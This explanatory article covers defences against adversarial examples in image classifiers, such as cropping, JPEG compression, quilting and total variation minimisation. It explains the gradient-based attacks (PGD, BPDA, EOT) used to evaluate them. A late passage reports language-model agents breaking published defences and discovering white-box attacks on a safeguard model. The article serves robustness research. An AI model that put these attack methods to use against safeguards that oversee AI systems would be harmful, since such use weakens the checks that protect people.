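# Randomised input transformations and denoising as defences against adversarial examples, and how each was evaluated

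## Adversarial examples, attackers and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change could make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

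Researchers have since proposed many defences. One family changes the image again before classifying it, for example by cropping it at random, mixing it with other images or passing it through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. A related family removes noise from the features that the classifier computes internally. Most of the well-known defences of both kinds date from 2017 to 2020. The papers that introduced them often reported high accuracy under attack, but other researchers who attacked the same defences with full knowledge of how they worked often found much lower accuracy, sometimes zero. To compare these figures, a reader needs to know how far the attacker could change the image and how much the attacker knew about the defence.

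### The attacker's problem

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights θ so as to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change δ to the image that raises the loss as far as possible:

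maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y, x + δ is an adversarial example. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Without it the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The definition assumes that a change within ε does not change the true class, so any change of label is the classifier's mistake.

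The size ‖δ‖ is usually either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may change every pixel by the full budget. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels up or down. Papers that rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 0.031. The ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it across many.

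*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses budgets that have become common reference points. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32 × 32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Budgets in ℓ2 are harder to compare across papers because they are scaled differently. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the ℓ2 length of the change by that of the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measures the root-mean-square change. On that scale, the *RobustBench* ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.009.

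Real attackers need not limit themselves to small changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the small-change threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a defence that withstands them may still fail against untargeted ones. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are closely related, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is weak evidence of a security problem.

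### Following the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels in an image. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker can shift the sum by εmn by raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an average weight size of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the sum moves by about 9.6, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

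In a deep network the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this single step made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

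The gradient is reliable only close to the point where the attacker computes it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, starting from a random point within the budget. The example below applies two steps with those settings to three pixels with invented gradients.

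| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Permitted range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 |
| Random start | 125 | 60 | 195 |
| Gradient at the start | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.01 |
| After the first step | 127 | 58 | 197 |
| New gradient | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.03 |
| Second step, before projection | 129 | 56 | 195 |
| Second step, after projection | 128 | 56 | 195 |

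Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so pixel 3 moves as far as pixel 1 on the first step although its gradient is fifty times smaller. On the second step, pixel 1 overshoots its range and the projection returns it to 128, while pixel 3 moves back because its gradient has changed sign. The one-step attack cannot make that correction. If the gradient at the original image has the signs +, − and +, the one-step attack moves the pixels directly to 128, 56 and 208.

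### Changing the image again

A transformation defence applies a function g to the input x before passing it to the classifier f, so the prediction is f(g(x)) instead of f(x). When an attacker submits x + δ, the classifier labels g(x + δ). The function might compress the image or rebuild it from a few of its pixels. Practitioners like such defences partly because they can work with an existing classifier without retraining it.

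For this to help, g must destroy the perturbation but keep enough of the picture for the classifier to recognise. Guo and colleagues thought this feasible because adversarial perturbations are small and their effect depends on exactly where they lie in the image, so shifting or smoothing the picture may disrupt them while leaving the object intact. Lossy compression discards detail that people barely notice, and *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this detail may include the perturbation.

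Many defenders add randomness. They draw a transformation t from a distribution T each time they classify an image, and take the prediction either from one draw or from an average over several, which approximates the expected output

𝔼[f(t(x))], with t drawn from T

Randomisation is meant to deny the attacker a fixed target. A perturbation fitted to one crop of the image may have no effect on the next, and the gradient from a single random draw is a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Guo and colleagues argued that the transformation g should ideally be complex, random and non-differentiable (so it provides no gradient to follow), because this would hinder even an attacker who knew both g and the classifier f.

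Both hopes are strongest when the attacker has computed δ against f alone. An attacker who works against f(g(x)) looks for changes that survive g, so g's removal of ordinary perturbations is weak evidence that it will remove these. Such an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT), or use the real g in the forward pass and a differentiable approximation in the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA). The attacker can also try again if an attempt against a random defence fails.

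### What the attacker knows

The weakest attacker, called oblivious, does not know about any defence and builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier. A gray-box attacker has the weights of the defender's classifier but does not know the input transformation. The two attackers differ when the defender has retrained the network on transformed images, because only the gray-box attacker then has the retrained weights.

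A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights. This attacker either queries the model and studies its outputs, or builds adversarial examples on another model and relies on them transferring to the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence except the random values the defender will draw. For example, if the defence crops images at random, this attacker knows how the defender chooses crops but not which crop will come next.

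Papers use these names inconsistently. Guo and colleagues call an attacker gray-box if they have the weights but no knowledge of the defence. Räber and colleagues call that attacker black-box, and reserve "gray-box" for someone who can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies "grey-box" to an attacker who may know the network's architecture but lacks its weights, which is nearly the reverse of Guo's usage. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's *SoK* (2024) reviewed recent attacks on image classifiers and concluded that the field had never properly formalised attacker knowledge, which made its results hard to compare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,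 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, includes a glossary meant to establish a common language. For older results, it is safer to check what the attacker knew and could access than to rely on the label.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should always assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even if everything but the key is public. A defender may still keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

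An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence after it has been fully specified, for instance by changing the loss or replacing a step that blocks the gradient. A standard attack run with its default settings is not adaptive, even if the attacker has full access to the weights. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker at all.

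### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack, naturally averaged over the random draws if the defence is randomised. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images for which no permitted change causes an error, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a poor attack can miss changes that would cause an error.

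The usual yardstick for other defences is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations,

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

and used PGD for the inner maximum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. It paid for this with a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences in 2018, they credited this network with 47% while bringing two ImageNet defences based on input transformations to 0%, though the difference in datasets rules out a direct comparison.

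Adversarial training has improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from *RobustBench*. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It combines adversarial training with the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which sparsifies the network's internal features after training. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255.

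None of these percentages means much without its conditions. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against several attackers, all with the same budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
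| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A paper that reported only the second row could present the network as almost immune. The gap between the last two rows comes from giving an attacker with the same knowledge 13 more steps.

The choice of attack matters just as much in newer work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one adversarial training method scores 51.31% on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to change into errors. Its designers, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, applied it to 49 published deterministic defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they found lower robust accuracy than originally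 reported for all but one defence, and the drop exceeded 30 points for eight of them.

Robust accuracy can also vary with the attacker's budget and the dataset. Räber and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier behind JPEG compression and measured 5.19% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier can resist. Bunzel's adversarially trained models average 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, with the same attack and budget on both.

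Croce and colleagues exclude randomised defences from *RobustBench* because a defence's predicted labels can vary between runs, and because the randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and standard attacks much less effective. They found no standard evaluation that worked reliably across such defences, so researchers had to design an adaptive attack for each one.

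## How attackers find gradients through a transformation

Most adaptive attacks on transformation defences are versions of PGD, so the attacker needs a gradient that shows how a change to the original image affects the loss after the transformation. A defence can spoil that gradient without making the classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but PGD steps in useless directions and misses them, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

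### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is an operation without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding pixels to a few levels, though numerical instability can have the same effect. Defenders sometimes cause them by accident. For example, one detector of adversarial examples measured the distance between an image's internal features and those of its nearest neighbours. Those distances are differentiable, but the neighbours change as the attacker alters the image, so the gradient for the current neighbours is unreliable.

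Stochastic gradients come from randomness, either in the network or in a transformation of the image, so each draw gives a different gradient.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences clean an image by running a neural network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, multiplies the derivatives of all these passes. Over 50 passes, a gradient scaled by 0.8 each time shrinks to about 1/70,000 of its original size, and one scaled by 1.2 each time grows about 9,100-fold.

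### A stand-in for the missing derivative

Write L(z) for the classifier's loss on an image z, with the weights and the true label held fixed. Behind a transformation g the loss is L(g(x)), and the chain rule gives its gradient as

∇ₓL(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(z), with z = g(x)

The matrix J(x) contains the derivative of every output pixel of g with respect to every input pixel. The other factor, ∇L(z), comes from the undefended classifier and is easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from J(x).

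Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) and sends each pixel to the nearest one, so g(x) = round(7x)/7. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 4/7, because 7 × 0.52 = 3.64. Pixels at 0.519 and 0.521 also become 4/7, so the slope of g at 0.52 is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at the seven points where the output jumps, where it does not exist. J(x) therefore reduces the gradient to zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

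But an attacker who lowers the pixel from 0.52 to 0.49 moves the output from 4/7 to 3/7. This change of 0.03, just inside a budget of 8/255, changes the classifier's input by 0.14. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 44% are close enough to a jump for the attacker to push them across it.

BPDA replaces the unusable derivative with that of a similar but smoother function. When g(x) is close to x, as it is for most transformations meant to clean an image, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. J(x) then becomes the identity matrix and drops out:

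∇ₓL(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(z), with z = g(x)

The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and uses that gradient to update the untransformed image.

Suppose the loss in the rounding example has a slope of −2 at 4/7, so that darkening the pixel raises the loss. The exact gradient through g is −2 × 0 = 0, but the BPDA gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. Using the BPDA gradient, PGD with a step size of 2/255 lowers the pixel from 0.520 to 0.512, 0.504 and 0.496. The rounded value stays at 4/7 for the first two steps and falls to 3/7 on the third.

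The approximation is not exact even when g(x) is very close to x, because two functions with similar values, such as rounding and the identity, can have quite different slopes. It works because the attacker can make changes as large as the budget allows, not just infinitesimal ones. As a pixel goes from 0 to 1, its rounded value also rises by 1, so a slope of 1 is right on average, although it is wrong at almost every point. Athalye and colleagues found that such gradients were good enough when averaged over many steps, though the attack often needed more steps than usual.

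The same idea works for an awkward layer anywhere in a network. If the network is a chain of layers f¹, f², …, fⁿ and layer fⁱ has no useful derivative, the attacker finds a differentiable function s whose outputs are close to those of fⁱ. The forward pass runs the real fⁱ, and the backward pass uses the derivative of s in its place:

∇ₓL ≈ J₁ᵀ · … · Jᵢ₋₁ᵀ · Jₛᵀ · Jᵢ₊₁ᵀ · … · Jₙᵀ · ∇L

Each J is the derivative matrix of one layer, evaluated at the values from the real forward pass. Using s in both directions would be simpler, but the attacker would then be following the gradient of a network that the defender does not run. Athalye and colleagues found this approach many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

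The identity function is a poor approximation of thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel exceeds k/10, so a pixel at 0.66 becomes 1111110000. To compute gradients, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" replaced entry k with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which stays at 0 until the pixel x passes k/10 and then rises with slope 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 was 50% in the defence's original evaluation and 0% under this BPDA attack.

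The choice of stand-in matters more for some defences than for others. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested three in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Against thermometer encoding at 4/255, attacks using the identity function reduced accuracy to 18.5%, while attacks using a small two-layer network trained to imitate the encoding reduced it to 3.7%. Against JPEG compression, the identity worked best, and they attributed this to the trained stand-ins overfitting a small amount of data.

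### Averaging over the randomness

If the defender draws a transformation t from a distribution T, the attacker wants a perturbation that raises the expected loss 𝔼[L(t(x))]. EOT estimates the gradient of that expectation from n independent draws t₁, …, tₙ:

∇ₓ𝔼[L(t(x))] = 𝔼[∇ₓL(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · [∇ₓL(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓL(tₙ(x))]

When T contains a finite number of transformations, the expected loss is a weighted sum, p₁L(t₁(x)) + p₂L(t₂(x)) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of choosing tᵢ. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities are constants as long as the defender picks t without regard to the image, so the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient. For a continuous range, such as rotations by any angle, the sum becomes an integral, and the equality still holds if the loss is differentiable and its gradients stay bounded.

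Suppose the defender picks one of two transformations with equal probability, and the gradient for some pixel is +3 under one and −1 under the other. The expected gradient is (3 − 1)/2 = +1, so brightening the pixel raises the expected loss. An attacker who samples only one transformation per step gets −1 half the time and darkens the pixel. PGD makes this worse by keeping only the sign, which gives the −1 as much weight as the +3. The pixel then moves up or down at random, and its average change is zero.

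Averaging before taking the sign restores the proper weights. The average of ten draws is negative only if at least eight of them are −1, which happens about 5.5% of the time. With 30 draws, the chance of a negative average falls to about 0.3%. Averaging takes more computation, since 100 steps with ten draws each require 1,000 gradients. Athalye and colleagues do not count this extra computation in a defence's favour, arguing that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

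Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of a network's units at random. Its original evaluation used only an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The probability of switching off a unit depends on the units' values, and therefore on the image, so a plain average leaves out part of the true gradient, but the attack still succeeded.

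Cropping and resizing are differentiable, so EOT alone is enough to attack them. For a transformation that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods by applying each random draw in the forward pass, using a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, and averaging the gradients over the draws. Athalye and colleagues used this combination against the image-reconstruction methods of Guo and colleagues, but it is less reliable against long chains of random transformations.

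### Bypassing a long computation

Athalye and colleagues proposed handling vanishing and exploding gradients by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable. Suppose g cleans an image through a long optimisation loop, and the attacker has a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can search over z without differentiating the loop.

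They tried this on Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits. Its generator network G turns a vector z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to find the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then gives that picture to the classifier. An attacker can use G as the function h and search for a picture G(z) that resembles the original digit but gets the wrong label. This search succeeded every time, with a mean ℓ2 change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

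If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. In practice, the search is imperfect and alters the pictures, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all these defences in one case study of nine papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The papers argued for white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee of it, although the one on the nearest-neighbour detector had not proposed it as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

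| Method | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
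| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the datasets and budgets differ. For example, cascade adversarial training was tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, about half that of the other CIFAR-10 methods. Comparing each result with the paper's own claim is more informative. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier, and the attack reduced this to 9%. For the two forms of adversarial training, the attacks did not invalidate the published claims.

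Some defences were also combined with adversarial training, which can hide that the defence itself contributes nothing. PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained classifier no extra robustness, and thermometer encoding made one less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was reported to reach 80% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack and did not learn to withstand a stronger one.

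### Warning signs and checklists

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be the stronger of the two, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more. Adversarial examples from another network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while its authors' white-box attack left 80%.
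- Attacks with no perturbation budget do not reach 100% success, as they should. The Defense-GAN authors' unbounded attack succeeded at most 30% of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

Each sign is good evidence that an attack is not working properly, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that it is working. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence did not depend on obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which shows none of the five signs. This defence adds random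 noise to a network's weights or internal features, learns how much to add, and also uses adversarial training.

Popovic and colleagues compared the noisy network with the same network trained adversarially without noise, on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, the noise seemed to help, raising accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack used EOT to average gradients over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made it less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks they tested, across two architectures and two budgets. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but accept that it may not expose every case.

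Randomised defences are especially likely to pass such a test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues observed that black-box attacks which estimate gradients from queries also tend to fail against randomised models. If noise defeats both kinds of attack, the black-box attack will not do better, so the second warning sign will not appear.

They advise evaluators of randomised defences to fix the randomness first, by drawing one random value, using it for every image and running the attack. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault. Once it succeeds, the evaluator restores the randomness gradually and checks that the success rate starts to fall. Without the first stage, a failed attack on the complete defence could be due to either the randomness or a mistake in the attack. They also warn defenders not to rely on having a huge number of possible random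 values, because an adversarial example that works on a moderate number of draws often works on new ones too.

Two of their other checks apply to any defence. If doubling the number of attack steps increases the success rate, the attack has not converged. Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools the classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on it.

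### By hand, by search and by language model

Adapting an attack to each defence takes a lot of work. For the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as evaluating them.

By 2020 almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had faced such an attack, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

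Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, guessed where the defence might fail, wrote a loss function to exploit that weakness, ran the attack and revised it based on the result. They paid particular attention to the loss because, in several evaluations, a higher loss did not reliably mean that the classifier was closer to an error, so even a perfect optimiser would fail. Their final attacks were consistently simpler than those in the defence papers, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

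A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of the job. Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a good combination of existing techniques. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by trying BPDA at each possible layer and removing layers where possible. It then chooses attack algorithms, loss functions and settings, including whether to use EOT and with how many draws. To save time, it tries each candidate on a small set of images and tests only the best quarter on a larger set. The program builds adversarial examples on the simplified network but counts only those that also fool the original.

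On ten of 24 defended models, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about equally well, typically in half the time. One model combined a weak classifier with JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the output scores. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.3%, which made the additions appear useful. The search removed the distorting layer and reduced accuracy to 5.2%, the same as for the classifier alone.

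Under attack at 8/255, random rotation lowered the accuracy of a strong adversarially trained network from 60.0% to 42.0% but raised that of the weak classifier from 5.2% to 13.5%. The search found a stronger attack than the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, by 7.5 points on the strong network and 8.8 points on the weak one.

The program can only recombine techniques that someone has put into it, but it came close to matching expert attacks that it did not contain. On two defences that Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0.16% and 0% accuracy, it reduced accuracy to 2.31% and 3.07%. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion therefore looks too strong for the routine part of the work, though Yao and colleagues still left inventing new kinds of attack to human experts.

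Language-model agents can also write the attack code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how many published defences such agents can break. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 that experts rewrote as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. By that rule, 20 steps of PGD would narrowly fail to break Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

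| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and considerably more capable ones have appeared since. The newer results are for attacks on language models rather than image classifiers. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that human attackers were still often more successful than automated methods against language models. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had discovered white-box attack algorithms with success rates of up to 80% against one safeguard model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

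## Random crops, resizing and image reconstruction

Both of the ImageNet defences in the ICLR 2018 study change the image at random before classifying it. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations, from random cropping to rebuilding the picture out of patches from other photographs. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enlarges the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame. Both teams reported good accuracy under attack, but neither tested its defence against an attacker who could use the full random transformation.

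### Five transformations

The cropping defence cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to 224 × 224, classifies all 30 and averages the predictions. Each crop covers about 16% of the image and is enlarged about 2.5 times in each direction. A perturbation fitted to the whole image therefore reaches the classifier in the wrong place and at the wrong scale.

Two other transformations discard fine detail. One rounds colours to 3 bits, as in the earlier BPDA example, and the other is JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100.

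The remaining two rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image that agrees with the rest. A random mask X contains a 1 for each value the defender keeps and a 0 for each value the defender drops. Given the submitted image x, the defender finds the reconstruction z that solves

minimise over z:  ‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

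where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The first term penalises disagreement with the kept values. The second, with λ = 0.03, penalises differences between neighbouring rows and columns in each colour channel k:

TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,:,k) − z(i−1,:,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(:,j,k) − z(:,j−1,k)‖₂ ]

The published formula has 1 − X where the one above has X, although X = 1 marks a kept pixel in the paper's text. Taken literally, the published formula would fit the reconstruction to the dropped values and ignore the kept ones. The code released by Guo and colleagues weights the kept values, as the text describes. With a drop rate of one half, the error makes no practical difference, because the dropped half is as random as the kept half. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) repeated the formula as printed.

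Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a flat grey area have the values 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50, because an attacker has added 0.03 to the middle one. If the mask drops the middle pixel, the solver fills it in as 0.50, which removes the perturbation and leaves both terms at zero. If the mask keeps all three, the first term favours leaving them unchanged and the second favours flattening them. One solver in the released code uses half the sum of squared differences as its first term, so the sum of the two terms is 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018 if the pixels are left alone and 0.0003 if all three are set to 0.51. The solver therefore flattens them, which reduces the error in the middle pixel from 0.03 to 0.01, but it also flattens real texture of the same size.

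Image quilting replaces the picture with pieces of other pictures. The defender first collects a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from ImageNet's training images, which the attacker has not altered. To process a new image, the defender:

1. divides it into overlapping 5 × 5 patches;
2. finds the K patches in the database whose pixel values are closest to each one;
3. picks one of those K at random;
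4. pastes the chosen patches together, cutting each overlap along the line where the join shows least.

With the released code's default overlap of two pixels, a 224 × 224 image needs 73 × 73 = 5,329 patches. If K is 10, the defender can produce up to 10⁵³²⁹ different versions of one image.

Guo and colleagues reasoned that a quilted image contains only pixels the attacker never modified, and that a database of real patches is unlikely to contain adversarial patterns. However, the submitted image still determines which patches the defender considers, so the attacker keeps some influence over the result.

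Both reconstruction methods require a lot of computation. Total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem for every image, and quilting is slow enough that the instructions for the released code recommend preparing the training images in advance.

### Testing against attackers who lack the transformation

Guo and colleagues built their adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a network that labels about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They used the fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the squared size of the change to the image plus a penalty, which falls to zero once a wrong class has a higher logit (the class score before conversion to a probability) than the original class. Without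 a defence, the one-step attack succeeded on 80–90% of images and the other three on nearly all.

In the first experiment, the defender transformed images only at test time. The attacker had the weights of the network, a ResNet-50, but did not know about the transformation. Averaging predictions over 30 crops gave 40–60% accuracy, while total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. Cropping had an advantage here because the network was trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images but not on quilted or reconstructed ones.

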